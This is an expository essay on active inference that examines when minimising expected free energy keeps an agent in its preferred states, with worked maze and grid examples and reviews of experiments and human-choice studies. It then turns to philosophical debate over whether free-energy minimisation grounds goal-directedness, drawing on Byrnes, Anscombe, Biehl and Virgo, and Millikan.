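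The work offers a way to compute plans. When the agent's beliefs link each step only to the one before, the number of quantities to adjust grows in proportion to the horizon. By contrast, storing the full joint belief in the first paper's T-maze required 180,256 numbers for four steps. Separating the entropy terms also lets researchers see which term produces which behaviour. These methods assume a single unknown θ with a short list of possible values, a restriction that *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) points out. RockSample had 8 possible values, Frozen Lake 15 and Wumpus World 25.

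An agent can use G without deriving it from a single variational objective. In *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent*, Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten (2025) derive exp(−G) separately and insert it into an otherwise standard inference scheme. They state that exp(−G) does not result from minimising the free energy of that scheme. Their simulated robot made small movements while it was unsure of their effects and larger ones later. It reached its target later than a conventional controller with the same model, but ended up closer to the target because it had learned more about how it moved.

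## When minimising expected free energy keeps an agent in its preferred states

An agent can expect to carry out the action sequences with the lowest expected free energy (G) even if nobody has proved that it must. Kiefer describes the preferred distribution as a model of the states a living system must remain within to persist, so an agent that acts on this expectation ought to stay in those states. Whether it does depends on how strong its preferences are, how it plans and what it knows.

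### Matching and maximising

An animal has two places to rest. Its preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to being comfortable and 0.1 to being uncomfortable. It can always tell which state it is in, so ambiguity is zero and G equals risk. The first place is always comfortable, so its G is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. The second is comfortable nine days in ten, which matches the preferred distribution exactly, so its G is 0. The animal therefore chooses the second place and is uncomfortable one day in ten, although it could have been comfortable every day.

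The choice reverses if we move the same randomness from the world to the senses. Now there is no wind, but in the second place the animal's skin signals discomfort one time in ten, at random. The predicted outcomes are the same as before, so risk over outcomes is still 0, but ambiguity is 0.325. The second place now has a G of 0.325, so the animal chooses the first. Discomfort counted as information when the animal could infer from it what the wind was doing, but now the animal can learn nothing from it.

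Some defenders regard matching as a feature. According to Sajid and colleagues, the agent should spend time in states that produce outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. But minimising G doesn't ensure this proportion over time. If the second place is always uncomfortable, its G is 2.303, and an animal that always takes the option with the lowest G will always be comfortable. One that samples from the softmax at a precision of 1 will be comfortable 90% of the time, because exp(−0.105) is 0.9 and exp(−2.303) is 0.1. At a precision of 4, it will be comfortable more than 99.9% of the time. So G produces matching when either the world or the agent's choices have the right amount of randomness.

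Stronger preferences make matching less of a problem. In the wind example, once the preferred probability of comfort exceeds about 0.963, the animal chooses the place that is always comfortable.

### Information the agent cannot use

The information term can also lead an agent away from what it prefers. In the food-and-cue maze, the animal's log preferences were 3 for food, −3 for no food and 0 for everything else. We now raise the log preference for the blank outcome at the starting position from 0 to 0.5, so the animal mildly likes staying there. With one step left, the scores are as follows.

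| Option | Expected negative log preference | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the cue place | 3.169 | 0.693 | 2.476 |
| Stay | 2.669 | 0 | 2.669 |
| Enter either arm | 3.169 | 0.368 | 2.801 |

The animal has no steps left after it reads the sign, so it gives up half a nat of preference without being able to use what it learned.

The standard economic measure of the sign's worth is the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966 as the difference between what a decision-maker can expect with the information and without it. With one step left, the sign is worth nothing. With two steps left, reading it lets the animal enter the correct arm, where the average log preference is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. Without the sign, its best last step is to stay, which gives 0.5. The sign is therefore worth 1.9 nats, but G assigns it 0.693 nats whether one step or two remain.

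Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, asks how good an approximation this is. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state directly.) Wei compares three planners, all of which update their beliefs as they go:

- The optimal planner takes into account that it will learn from future outcomes and can act on what it learns.
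- The naive planner plans as if it would never observe anything again.
- The G planner plans like the naive one but adds the information gain to its reward.

Wei's main theorem limits how much reward the second and third planners lose compared with the first. If a reward one step later counts for d times as much as a reward now, the limits are

naive planner: A + K d R I / (1 − d)²

G planner: A + K d R I / (1 − d)² − K I / (1 − d)

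R is the largest reward and I is the optimal planner's average information gain per step. K grows as the situations the planners reach differ more from those the optimal planner reaches, and A covers differences in their choices. The limit on the loss is smaller for the G planner, but usually not by much. If d is 0.95 and R is 3, the last term removes less than 2% of the term before it. A smaller limit also doesn't prove that the loss is smaller.

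The theorem needs three assumptions. The first is that preferences are strong enough for the expected reward from an observation to outweigh the information the agent can no longer gain afterwards. The second is that the G planner's choices are no worse, by a certain measure, than the naive planner's in the situations the optimal planner reaches. Wei considers this reasonable because the bonus encourages information seeking, but the assumption comes close to presupposing that the bonus helps. The third is that every action brings at least 2 nats of information. The maze can't satisfy this because the food has only two possible locations, so finding it yields at most 0.693 nats. Gaining 2 nats would require at least eight possibilities, and the agent would have to gain that much at every step. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many problems the value of information soon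 falls to zero, so the three planners hardly differ.

Wei also explains why an agent may be "distracted" by information. It can gain information only while it is uncertain, so the bonus makes uncertainty valuable to the agent. An animal with weak enough preferences would press the lever that hides the food again, so that it had something to learn from the sign.

### Strong preferences and contingent plans

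A natural remedy is to strengthen the preferences until they outweigh the information. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when this makes an active inference agent maximise reward. They define the preferred distribution by

C(s) ∝ exp(β × reward of s)

where β sets the strength of the preferences. As β grows without limit, C concentrates on the states with the highest reward. The sequence with the lowest G is then also one with the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, G favours those that leave the future state most open while keeping its outcomes unambiguous. The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state and that its inferences are exact.

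The best fixed sequence may be worse than the best contingent plan. Da Costa and colleagues call an agent Bellman optimal if it does at least as well as any other agent could from every state and at every time. They prove that the standard method, which scores fixed sequences by G, is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead, but not in general when it plans further. The standard method counts every continuation of an action, including those the agent would never choose once it saw the result. Sophisticated inference leaves those continuations out and is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps.

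The proof uses preferences over states, but the maze shows the same pattern with preferences over outcomes. The table gives the animal's first action with the log preferences above, including the 0.5 for the blank, and then with all of them doubled. For fixed sequences, we score each step separately and add the scores, as is common.

| Log preferences | Steps left | Action with most expected reward | Fixed sequences scored by G | Sophisticated inference |
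|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Stay | Read the sign | Read the sign |
| Original | 2 | Read the sign | Read the sign | Read the sign |
| Doubled | 1 | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Doubled | 2 | Read the sign | Stay | Read the sign |

Doubling the preferences stops the animal from reading a useless sign, but an animal that compares fixed sequences then also ignores the useful one. It stays at the start for both steps and gets no food, because no fixed sequence can use the sign and the information bonus is now too small to make up for the lost blank. Of the combinations in the table, only doubled preferences with sophisticated inference give the right action both with one step left and with two.

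The first row also shows that sophisticated inference isn't enough without strong preferences. Wei points out that such a planner's expected reward already includes the full value of information, so the information gain in G is an extra term. The agent maximises reward only to the extent that its preferences outweigh that term.

Da Costa and colleagues doubt that reward maximisation is the right standard, since people also explore and keep their options open. That is a fair point about people, but if the preferred distribution is supposed to describe the states an organism needs to be in, it matters that an agent can leave those states for information it will never use.

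### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

So far the animal has known what its actions do. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* shows another way to misjudge risk, which can affect an agent that still has to learn this. The agents had to move from the top left to the bottom right of a grid of nine squares. They could see where they were but didn't know at first where each move led. The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. Hard preferences put nearly all the probability on one square, while soft preferences spread it according to distance from the goal. The preferences also either stayed the same at every time step or used shaping, which gave the agent a different target square for each step to trace out a route.

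Ten agents ran for 200 episodes of five steps under each of the four combinations. All the agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Those with soft, shaped preferences took until about episode 17 to learn, and some still failed occasionally. The agents without shaping improved at first, got much worse at around episode 50, then recovered. After that, at least 60% of them succeeded in most episodes. The unshaped agents spent 15% of their time at the goal with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones. An agent that reached the goal on the last step of every episode would have spent 20% of its time there.

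The failures have been traced to the risk term. An agent that has rarely tried a sequence doesn't know where it leads, so its predictions are spread over many squares. A spread-out prediction can be closer to the preferred distribution than a confident prediction of the wrong square.

Suppose the goal has a preferred probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares has 0.01. The risk at a given step is 4.605 if the agent is certain it will be on a wrong square, but 1.906 if it has no idea where it will be. The shortest route to the goal takes four moves and passes through three wrong squares first. If the agent knows the route, its total risk is 3 × 4.605 + 0.083 = 13.90. An unfamiliar sequence that leaves the agent completely uncertain at all four steps has a total risk of 7.62, so an agent that minimised only risk would choose it over the route to its goal.

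Variational free energy (F) partly compensates for the bias towards the unfamiliar, because F is higher for sequences with uncertain consequences. The agents also chose each action by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that included it at that step, which often gave the right move even when the most probable sequence was bad. The researchers point out that the bias also gives agents an extra incentive to explore, and the agents without shaping did learn more about the grid. They suggest that softer preferences limit the error, but a difference between 15% and 14.2%, with ten agents in each group, is weak evidence for that. Shaping is more effective because the preferred square at each step is one the agent can be on by then, but someone has to know the route to provide it.

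### Agents that learn their own world models

In most tests of G, including the 2026 maze and grid experiments, the researchers gave the agent most of its model. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tests agents that start with an untrained neural network and must learn how the world responds to them. The agents plan 40 steps ahead, using the objective that includes both G and the planning correction. Their information gain comes from reducing uncertainty about the network's last layer.

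The agents had four tasks: to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, to drive a weak car out of a valley, to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line, and to swing up a pole by moving the cart it hangs from. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gave an agent no direction until the agent had found the goal. Each method had ten runs of ten episodes, and each run started with different random networks. The table shows the average share of the tenth episode that agents spent at the goal. The tuned rival is PETS, an established planner with its own learned model, plus an exploration bonus whose weight the researchers chose separately for each task.

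| Task | Full objective | Preferences only | Tuned rival | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 3% |
| Car in valley | 38% | 0% | 33% | 32% |
| Two-part arm | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| Pole on cart | 89% | 89% | 42% | 5% |

The car results are weak evidence about control, since a car that gets past the hilltop stays in the goal region without further control. On the other tasks, the full objective did better than the tuned rival. Nuijten and de Vries chose this measure after seeing the runs. Their planned measure, the number of successful runs, leads to much the same conclusions, except that the advantage over the tuned rival is no longer significant for the arm and becomes significant for the car.

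Removing the information terms severely reduced performance in three of the four tasks. If the goal is more than 40 steps away, an agent that has only preferences rates every plan equally, so it stays near its starting point. In the arm task, such agents had visited 0.2% of the possible states by the tenth episode, compared with 17% for agents with the full objective. The pole is light enough for random movements to swing it up, so agents without the information terms found that goal by chance. Agents also didn't need these terms when the reward increased gradually towards the goal. Information gain therefore helps an agent reach its preferred states mainly when its preferences don't indicate which plan to choose.

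The strength of the preferences also matters. In the main experiments, the goal was about 7 nats better than anywhere else. In further tests with six runs on each of three tasks, making the preferences up to ten times stronger did no harm. With preferences ten times weaker, only four of the six runs succeeded with the pendulum and two of the six with the pole, because the other agents kept exploring instead of staying at the goal. The usable range was fairly wide, and one setting worked for all four tasks. But the researchers expect the right setting to change in larger problems, where there is more to learn and the preferences stay the same size.

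At the original setting, information gain faded as the agents learned. In the last ten episodes of 100-episode runs, they spent 82% of the time at the goal with the pendulum and 90% with the pole. This is good evidence that, in simple tasks where the researchers supply the preferences, minimising G can bring an agent to its preferred states and keep it there.

### Human choices

Several studies have tested whether people choose as G predicts. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, people chose between two offers, each containing one to four different snacks, knowing that chance would decide which snack they got from the chosen offer. Someone who maximises expected utility cares only about how much they like the snacks on average. Risk also falls as the entropy of the outcome rises, so someone who minimises risk should lean towards the offer with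 more snacks. For four equally likely snacks, the entropy term lowers risk by ln 4 = 1.386 nats relative to a single certain snack. Participants favoured variety as well as utility.

*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* compared the same two models in a different task with 24 people. The model with entropy explained more of the variation in choices for 21 of them, and the probability that it was the more common of the two in the population was above 0.99. Overall, it explained 81% of the variation, only slightly more than the other model's 78%. Together, these results show that many people have a small preference for entropy, but that it explains little of what they do.

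Both studies test the difference between matching and maximising, but not whether people seek information in the way G requires. The results would also fit a utility maximiser who likes variety.

*Active inference and the two-step task* comes closer to testing information seeking. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one of two second choices, whose chances of reward slowly change, so checking an option one hasn't tried recently can be useful. The researchers reanalysed four public datasets and found that active inference described people's behaviour better than reinforcement learning in two of them. They also warn that without the information term, an active inference agent can behave almost exactly like a reward maximiser, especially in simple tasks, so data from such tasks can't be used to distinguish the theories.

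Another difficulty is that researchers often let the terms of G vary independently. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* fitted active inference and two kinds of reinforcement learning to each participant's choices, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Its active inference model had five free parameters, including separate weights for three parts of G, while the simplest reinforcement learning model had two. Fitting such a model can show that novelty attracts people, but G fixes the relative weights of its parts. Changing the strength of the preferences can account for one free weight, but not for all of them. Testing G itself would require comparing the model with one in which the weights are equal.

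### Wrong models, unreachable preferences and short horizons

An agent computes G from its own forecasts, so its success depends on their accuracy. If someone swaps the signs in the maze, the animal will enter the wrong arm, expecting food with probability 0.9 when the actual probability is 0.1. It can recover if it treats the meaning of the signs as something to learn.

Learning doesn't help if the model can't represent what happens. Nuijten and de Vries also tried the pole task with walls close to the cart. Their network could describe only smooth motion. None of the six runs succeeded, nor did any run of the rival methods. Collisions made up 18% of the data but 62% of the error in the predicted speed of the cart.

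Preferences that the agent can't fully satisfy cause a different problem. If the preferred distribution covers only states in which the animal is alive, death has a preferred probability of zero. Any option with the slightest chance of death then has an infinite G, and if every option carries some danger, the animal can't rank them. We could give death a preferred probability of 0.001 instead, but then a safe option has a G of 0.0010, while an option with one chance in a thousand of death has a G of 0. Even two chances in a thousand give a G of only 0.0004, which is still lower than that of the safe option. An animal that chose the one-in-a-thousand option every day would have a 31% chance of dying within a year. Drawing the choice from the softmax would not help much, because the differences in G are so small that the animal would choose the three options almost equally often.

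A less drastic case occurred in the car task, where the preferences peaked at the edge of the goal region, on the slope just below the hilltop. As the agents learned to control the car, they tried to stop it there instead of letting it roll on to where it would have stayed by itself. Their time in the goal region fell from 66% in the second episode to 38% in the tenth.

The last condition is that the agent looks far enough ahead. Information gain can make up for a short horizon only while there is something to learn. An animal that knows its surroundings perfectly, with food 50 steps away and a horizon of 40, has no reason to leave its dark room. Reinforcement learning agents often deal with this by learning how much reward each state leads to in the long run. Nuijten and de Vries propose a hierarchy instead, in which a higher planner sets nearby preferences for a lower one. The higher planner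 makes far fewer decisions and so has less to learn from. In their preliminary tests, a third level had still not learned its task after 100 episodes.

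## Reading goals into a variational objective

We need more than a minimised quantity to conclude that behaviour is goal-directed. A thrown ball follows a path that minimises a quantity called the action, but nobody thinks the ball is trying to minimise anything. An animal that reads a sign and then fetches food, however, seems to act for the sake of the food. The teleological reading of active inference interprets a system that minimises free energy, whether F or G, as acting for a goal.

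Some proponents state this reading outright. *A variational synthesis of evolutionary and developmental dynamics* (Friston, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) says that the form of variational free energy "licences a teleological interpretation" in which an organism's internal states hold beliefs about the environment and its actions change the environment to fit those beliefs. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* is more guarded, saying that making actions with a low G probable leads to "apparently purposeful activity".

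Writers can easily drop the qualification that self-organising systems only look as if they are driven to minimise free energy. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* includes "look as if they" in brackets, but its next sentence calls minimising free energy the "fundamental imperative" of such systems, from thermostats and viruses to human civilisations. *Immunoceptive inference* omits the bracketed words, though it acknowledges that some of the theory's terms may seem anthropomorphic.

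### Three strengths of the reading

The statement that an organism minimises G can mean three things:

- **Representation:** The organism has internal states that stand for its forecasts and preferences, computes G from them, and acts on the result.
- **As-if behaviour:** The organism behaves as it would if it did this, whatever happens inside it.
- **Description:** G is a scientist's tool for summarising or predicting what the organism does.

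Each claim needs different evidence. Suppose we make the animal in the maze hungrier, but it still visits the sign first. If it represents its preferences, something in its brain should have changed even though its choice did not. The as-if claim requires only that its choices match those of a G-minimiser, including in mazes nobody has tried. The descriptive claim requires only that the formula is useful.

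Gottwald and Braun observe that active inference models often mix two kinds of explanation that biologists distinguish. An ultimate explanation gives the purpose of a behaviour, and a proximate one gives the mechanism that produces it. Choices that fit G may support an ultimate explanation, but they don't show which mechanism produced them.

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* tries to go beyond the as-if claim and asks whether calling a physical system's motion "inference" is "just teleological window-dressing". The worry is that in variational inference, changing the belief lowers F only by shrinking the gap between the belief and the exact posterior. In the physical argument, that gap is zero by definition, so the system can't be shrinking it. The paper answers that, under certain assumptions about noise, the system's most probable paths obey the equations of a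 Bayesian filter, an algorithm engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy readings.

A system can obey the equations of a filter without using its state as an estimate. A stone warms or cools at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and the air's. The simplest Bayesian filter for a randomly drifting quantity, once it has reached a steady state, updates its estimate by the same equation. We could use the stone's temperature to estimate the recent air temperature, but the stone doesn't use it for anything. In a ship's navigation computer, the steering depends on the filter's output, which gives us a reason to say that the output represents the ship's position.

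### Who supplies the goal?

The animal in the maze wants food because we gave food a log preference of 3. G explains how that preference leads the animal to the sign and then to the correct arm, but not why food is a goal. Parr and Friston acknowledge something similar, writing that the theory turns the problem of expressing an organism's constraints into one of "specifying the right set of priors".

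In robotics this is no drawback, because the engineer is supposed to choose the goal. In *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022) describe their planner as working "in a teleological framework". They tested it on a simulated mobile agent and a humanoid robot that handled objects. The behaviour is clearly directed at a goal, but the user supplies that goal, either as an image of a state to reach or as a process, such as moving around an object.

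A defender might reply that some purposeful behaviour needs no preferences. In a simulation that Friston and colleagues have used in several papers, an agent looks at a picture of a face through a small moving window and has to work out whether the face is upright, inverted or rotated. It has no preferences about the answer, so only information gain distinguishes one eye movement from another. Over eight eye movements, it looked at informative parts of the picture, tended not to return to places it had just inspected, and became increasingly confident, correctly, that the face was upright.

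This agent does seem to be trying to find something out, although no preferred distribution gives it that goal. But the researchers supplied the three hypotheses, and the goal comes from the objective itself. As Millidge and colleagues argued, the formula for G places a value on information by construction.

A better reply is that evolution supplies an organism's preferences and the modeller only has to discover them. Friston, Friedman and colleagues develop this idea mathematically. In their account, an organism's genes and the conditions it starts life in encode a generative model. The organism acts on that model during its life, and natural selection favours the models that do well. One of their examples is a culture of bacteria exposed to a new antibiotic. At first, the bacteria's model assigns a high probability to an intact cell wall and a low probability to antibiotic inside the cell.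 Over generations, selection changes the model so that it also predicts high levels of an enzyme that breaks down the antibiotic.

The derivation assumes that, once evolution has reached a steady state, the probability of a genotype is proportional to the probability of the life its carrier leads, given that genotype. This can't be true in general. A mutation that always stops an embryo at the same early stage makes the embryo's life extremely predictable without making the mutation common. Friston and colleagues consider the assumption plausible but say they did not examine when it holds, and the paper contains no simulations.

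We can accept the evolutionary reply without relying on this derivation. According to that reply, natural selection explains why food is a goal, and the explanation would be just as good if animals maximised utility.

### Preferences that fit anything

We can make G fit almost any behaviour if we choose an agent's preferences after observing it. Suppose that each available action leads to a different outcome, and that we set the preferred probability of each outcome to its observed frequency. Then G for each action is the negative logarithm of that action's frequency, and the softmax of −G at a precision of 1 reproduces the frequencies exactly. Even a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time can be modelled this way, as an agent whose preferred probability of heads is 0.7.

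Choosing beliefs also gives us a lot of freedom. The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, concerns decision rules that no other rule can improve on in one state of the world without doing worse in another. If there are finitely many states, every such rule is optimal under some prior. Some behaviour is still ruled out, because the theorem takes the agent's losses as given and does not cover rules that are worse than some alternative. If we may choose the losses too, hardly anything is ruled out. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable prior exists, not that the agent holds it.

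For example, suppose an animal in the maze always enters the left arm without reading the sign. It may like food as much as before and be 90% sure that the food is on the left, or it may dislike food just as strongly and be 90% sure that the food is on the right. In both cases, G is 1.075 for the left arm, 2.816 for the sign, 3.141 for staying and 4.915 for the right arm. We therefore cannot tell from the animal's first choice whether it is seeking food or avoiding it.

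Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues more broadly that the free energy principle is an unfalsifiable tautology, and notes that its proponents accept this. The principle follows from something like the assumption that a thing regulates itself and holds together, so anything we can derive from the principle we can also derive from that assumption. This need not make it useless. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conserved quantities, also follows from its premises, yet physicists keep running into it when they work on practical problems. But Byrnes reports that every concrete claim about the brain's algorithms encountered so far has been easier to discuss without the principle.

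One reader replied below the post that the same complaints would apply to Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general formulation of physics that nobody wants to discard. Byrnes answered that nobody says stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, whereas writers on free energy do say that agents learn a model of the world in order to minimise free energy. An organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform environment might survive without learning anything, and the principle would still apply to it. I find no gap in this answer for the principle itself, but another reader pointed out that active inference is a separate theory about how agents work, and that it could be false.

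*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* makes the same distinction, saying that the principle itself can't be falsified but that anyone who commits to a specific generative model thereby commits to a falsifiable theory. This answers the objection if the researcher fixes the model before looking at the behaviour it must predict. If we showed both versions of our animal a sign they trust, pointing right, the one that likes food should go right and the one that dislikes it should go left. We can't test the bent coin this way, because its "preferences" predict only the frequencies we took them from.

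### Predictions and desires

One objection to active inference is that it treats a desire as a kind of prediction, and so loses the difference in how desires and beliefs relate to the world. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Desires are like the list because they are meant to change the world, while beliefs are like the record because they should change to fit it.

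Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) call predictive processing "anti-Humean" because it explains action by a web of probabilistic beliefs without mentioning desires. David Hume held that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) argues that the dark-room problem shows how serious this difficulty is. Klein finds the solutions available within predictive coding either empirically inadequate or too demanding to compute. The free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world. Klein is more hopeful about real organisms, which may embody motivation in various ways consistent with the principle.

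*Beyond desire?* replies that the worry is misplaced, because desires emerge as webs of prior "beliefs". The quotation marks matter because a desire for food should not weaken after repeated failures to find it, although a forecast of finding it should. Suppose the animal's preferred probability of food is 0.9, as if based on ten visits of which nine were successful, and the animal then finds nothing on 90 visits. If the preferred probability were updated like a forecast, it would fall to 9 in 100, or 0.09, and the starving animal would be close to preferring starvation.

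A better reply is that G keeps forecasts separate from preferences, so the preferred distribution can function as a desire. The same reply handled the case of the drinker on the way to a party. But anyone who gives this reply must drop the claim to have explained action without desires, and it doesn't work for Parr and Friston's generalised free energy, in which preferences distort forecasts.

Byrnes objects to the merger on different grounds. After a failed prediction, the brain can observe what it should have predicted, but after a failed action, it can't observe which action would have succeeded. Byrnes concludes that the brain must use at least partly different algorithms for prediction and action.

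This is true of an agent that learns only by trial and error, but a planner with a model of the world can often work out what it should have done. If the animal thinks both arms are equally likely to hold the food and finds the left one empty, it can infer a 0.9 probability that the food is on the right. Still, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues found that planning weights the entropy terms in the variational objective differently from other kinds of inference, so Byrnes's conclusion is partly true even for planners.

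### Persisting and having something at stake

Philosophers in the enactive tradition, who explain mind in terms of life, object that staying in characteristic states is not enough for having a goal. A stone stays in its characteristic states for longer than any animal does, but it has no goal because nothing can go well or badly for it, as things can for an animal.

Bruineberg and colleagues say that living systems maintain their organisation in "precarious conditions", meaning that they could enter states in which they would lose it. A mouse, for instance, has to avoid places where a bird of prey can see it. The stone also meets this condition, because a hammer could destroy it. But unlike the stone, a mouse has to act to survive, because it will starve if it does nothing.

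Proponents of the free energy principle have looked for a mathematical difference between living and nonliving things. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* asks what distinguishes a candle flame from a concierge, since its derivation up to that point covers both. It suggests that living things are large enough for random fluctuations to average out, which leaves predictable, often rhythmic motion. But it also gives the motion of heavenly bodies as a standard example of such motion, and planets aren't alive. The paper restricts the principle to things with enough internal dynamics, which may exclude some planets, but for reasons unrelated to having a stake.

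The paper also suggests that things differ in how far ahead their models predict. This separates a planning animal from a stone, but a chess program also searches many moves ahead, and losing a game does it no harm.

Many critics instead argue that what an organism has at stake is its self-production. It continually makes the parts that keep it going, which biologists call autopoiesis. But *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) argues that this doesn't ground goals either. Autocatalysis, in which the products of a chemical reaction speed up that reaction, meets the definition without being purposeful. Theories of this kind also can't explain who ultimately benefits, and self-organising systems use up the energy sources they depend on.

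A candle flame sustains itself by melting the wax that feeds it, yet it doesn't seem to have a stake in continuing to burn. This suggests that depending on one's own activity isn't sufficient for having a stake, though self-production may be necessary. We can't tell from the expected free energy G whether a system has a stake, because G has the same value for an animal that needs the food and for a simulation that doesn't.

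### The model and the organism

The last objection is that the teleological reading mistakes a scientist's model of an animal for a model inside the animal, which is like inferring that planets solve differential equations because astronomers use them to calculate orbits.

Some of the theory's own comparisons leave it open to the objection. Parr and Friston liken free energy to a Lagrangian, the function from which physicists derive how a system moves, but a ball does not contain its Lagrangian. *A tale of two densities* says that internal states "can be interpreted as" encoding beliefs about what lies outside, which by itself supports only the descriptive claim.

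The mathematics is also symmetrical. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* points out that if we swap the labels "internal" and "external", we can tell the same story about the outside world tracking the organism. Bruineberg and colleagues use this symmetry to describe an environment as "learning" about the people in it. When people cut across the corner of a park, they wear a path into the grass, which attracts more people. This description is helpful for modelling both sides together. But nobody would conclude from it that the park believes anything about the walkers or wants them to take the shortcut, so the same mathematics can't establish that the walkers have beliefs and wants.

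One reply is to accept only the descriptive claim. A more ambitious reply is to treat the model as a hypothesis about what is inside the organism and test it. A simulation of handwriting shows what such a test could look like. The agent's model contained a series of invisible points that pulled its finger along, although its world contained only the joints of an arm. One of its internal states became active during downstrokes but not upstrokes, both when the agent wrote and when it watched the same movements, somewhat like the "mirror neurons" found in monkeys.

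In the simulation, the representation claim is true because the programmers put the model there. For a person who is writing, the claim predicts that we should find similar activity in the brain, and that disturbing it should change the writing in specific ways. Finding one neuron with such activity would be weak evidence, since other theories of movement could predict it too. But it would be the right kind of evidence, and we have none of that kind for the planet.

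### Formal conditions for beliefs and goals

If a good fit isn't enough to show that a system has goals, we need stricter conditions, and Biehl and Virgo (2022) propose two in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. We first choose a POMDP (a decision problem with hidden states) and a map that assigns a belief about the hidden state to each physical state of the system. The first condition is that after each observation, the belief assigned to the system's new physical state must be the one Bayes' rule gives. The second is that the system's actions must be optimal given those beliefs.

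Some systems fail the condition on beliefs. Suppose a switch is "on" after a cold reading and "off" after a warm one, the readings are correct 80% of the time, and the room is equally likely to be cold or warm and doesn't change. The probability that the room is cold should be 0.8 after one cold reading and 0.941 after two. The switch is in the same position both times, so no map from its position to beliefs can give both probabilities. If the readings are always correct, this problem doesn't arise, because the last reading determines whether the room is cold or warm.

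Even a stone satisfies the condition on actions for any decision problem in which the reward is the same whatever happens, because every action is then optimal. We have to exclude such trivial problems before we can learn anything about goals from the conditions. Biehl and Virgo present their definition as a step towards a formal account of agency, and say that POMDPs aren't the only way to define a goal.

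An animal that minimises G can fail the second condition. The animal in the earlier example mildly likes staying at the start but, with one step left, reads a sign it can't use. With both arms closed, it still reads the sign if it doesn't know where the food is. If it does know, it stays, because staying has a G of 2.669 and reading has a G of 3.169.

No reward in an ordinary POMDP makes both choices strictly best. When the animal is unsure, the expected reward for either reading or staying is the average of that action's rewards with the food on the left and with the food on the right. If staying is better in each case, it must also be better on average. The choices can still be optimal if the animal wrongly expects the arms to reopen, because the sign would then be worth reading. An observer could therefore explain the same behavior by either a preference for information or a false belief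 about the future.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) allows for this ambiguity by considering every assignment of beliefs that fits a system's observable behaviour, including beliefs about an environment very different from the real one. Work on the free energy principle, by contrast, tends to look for a single privileged assignment, which connects the system's internal states to its actual environment. This assignment is more informative if we have a reason to privilege it, but behaviour alone doesn't provide one.

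### Function and error

Barandiaran and Rama argue in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that teleological explanations must allow for error, because describing a system in terms of goals presupposes that it might not achieve them. For example, we say that a heart works badly, but not that a planet orbits badly.

The bent coin fails this requirement. Its preferred distribution is whatever it does most, so nothing it does in the long run can count as a failure. The same is true of any organism whose preferences we infer from the states it usually occupies. A system can err only if its preferred distribution comes from something other than the behaviour we are judging.

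Theories of biological function offer such a standard. According to an account associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection preserved it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping explains why animals have hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. Under this account, the preferred distribution in active inference would describe the outcomes that selection favoured in the organism's ancestors.

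A history of selection gives a thing its function; minimising free energy, and so persisting, is not enough. A marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl also persists, but marbles were not selected for rolling downhill. We would therefore need evidence about the history of selection even if we knew that an organism minimised G.

This standard has problems too. A molecule-for-molecule copy of a mouse that formed by chance would have no functions and therefore no goals, although it would look for cheese just as a mouse would. People also have goals that selection can't have favoured directly, such as having no children. The standard works best for simple organisms and for basic needs such as food and warmth. For a person's own projects, we have to look at how that person forms plans and responds when those plans go wrong.

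### A thermostat, a bacterium and a planning animal

These criteria don't all give the same answer, as three examples show.

| | Thermostat | Bacterium | Planning animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule | only if each reading settles the matter | possible, using a short memory | yes, by assumption |
| Compares future action sequences | no | no | yes |
| Source of the standard for error | its maker | natural selection | natural selection and its own preferences |
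| Must act to go on existing | no | yes | yes |

A simple thermostat turns on a heater when the temperature falls below a set point. We can say that it predicts a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true, but Byrnes doubts that this helps us understand it. To test the idea, Byrnes asks, among other questions, what happens if two thermostats, say one set to 18 °C and the other to 20 °C, control one heater. The room stays at about 18 °C if the heater needs a signal from both, and at about 20 °C if a signal from either is enough. This is easy to see in terms of feedback, but to describe the pair as having a preferred temperature, we first have to work out what the wiring does.

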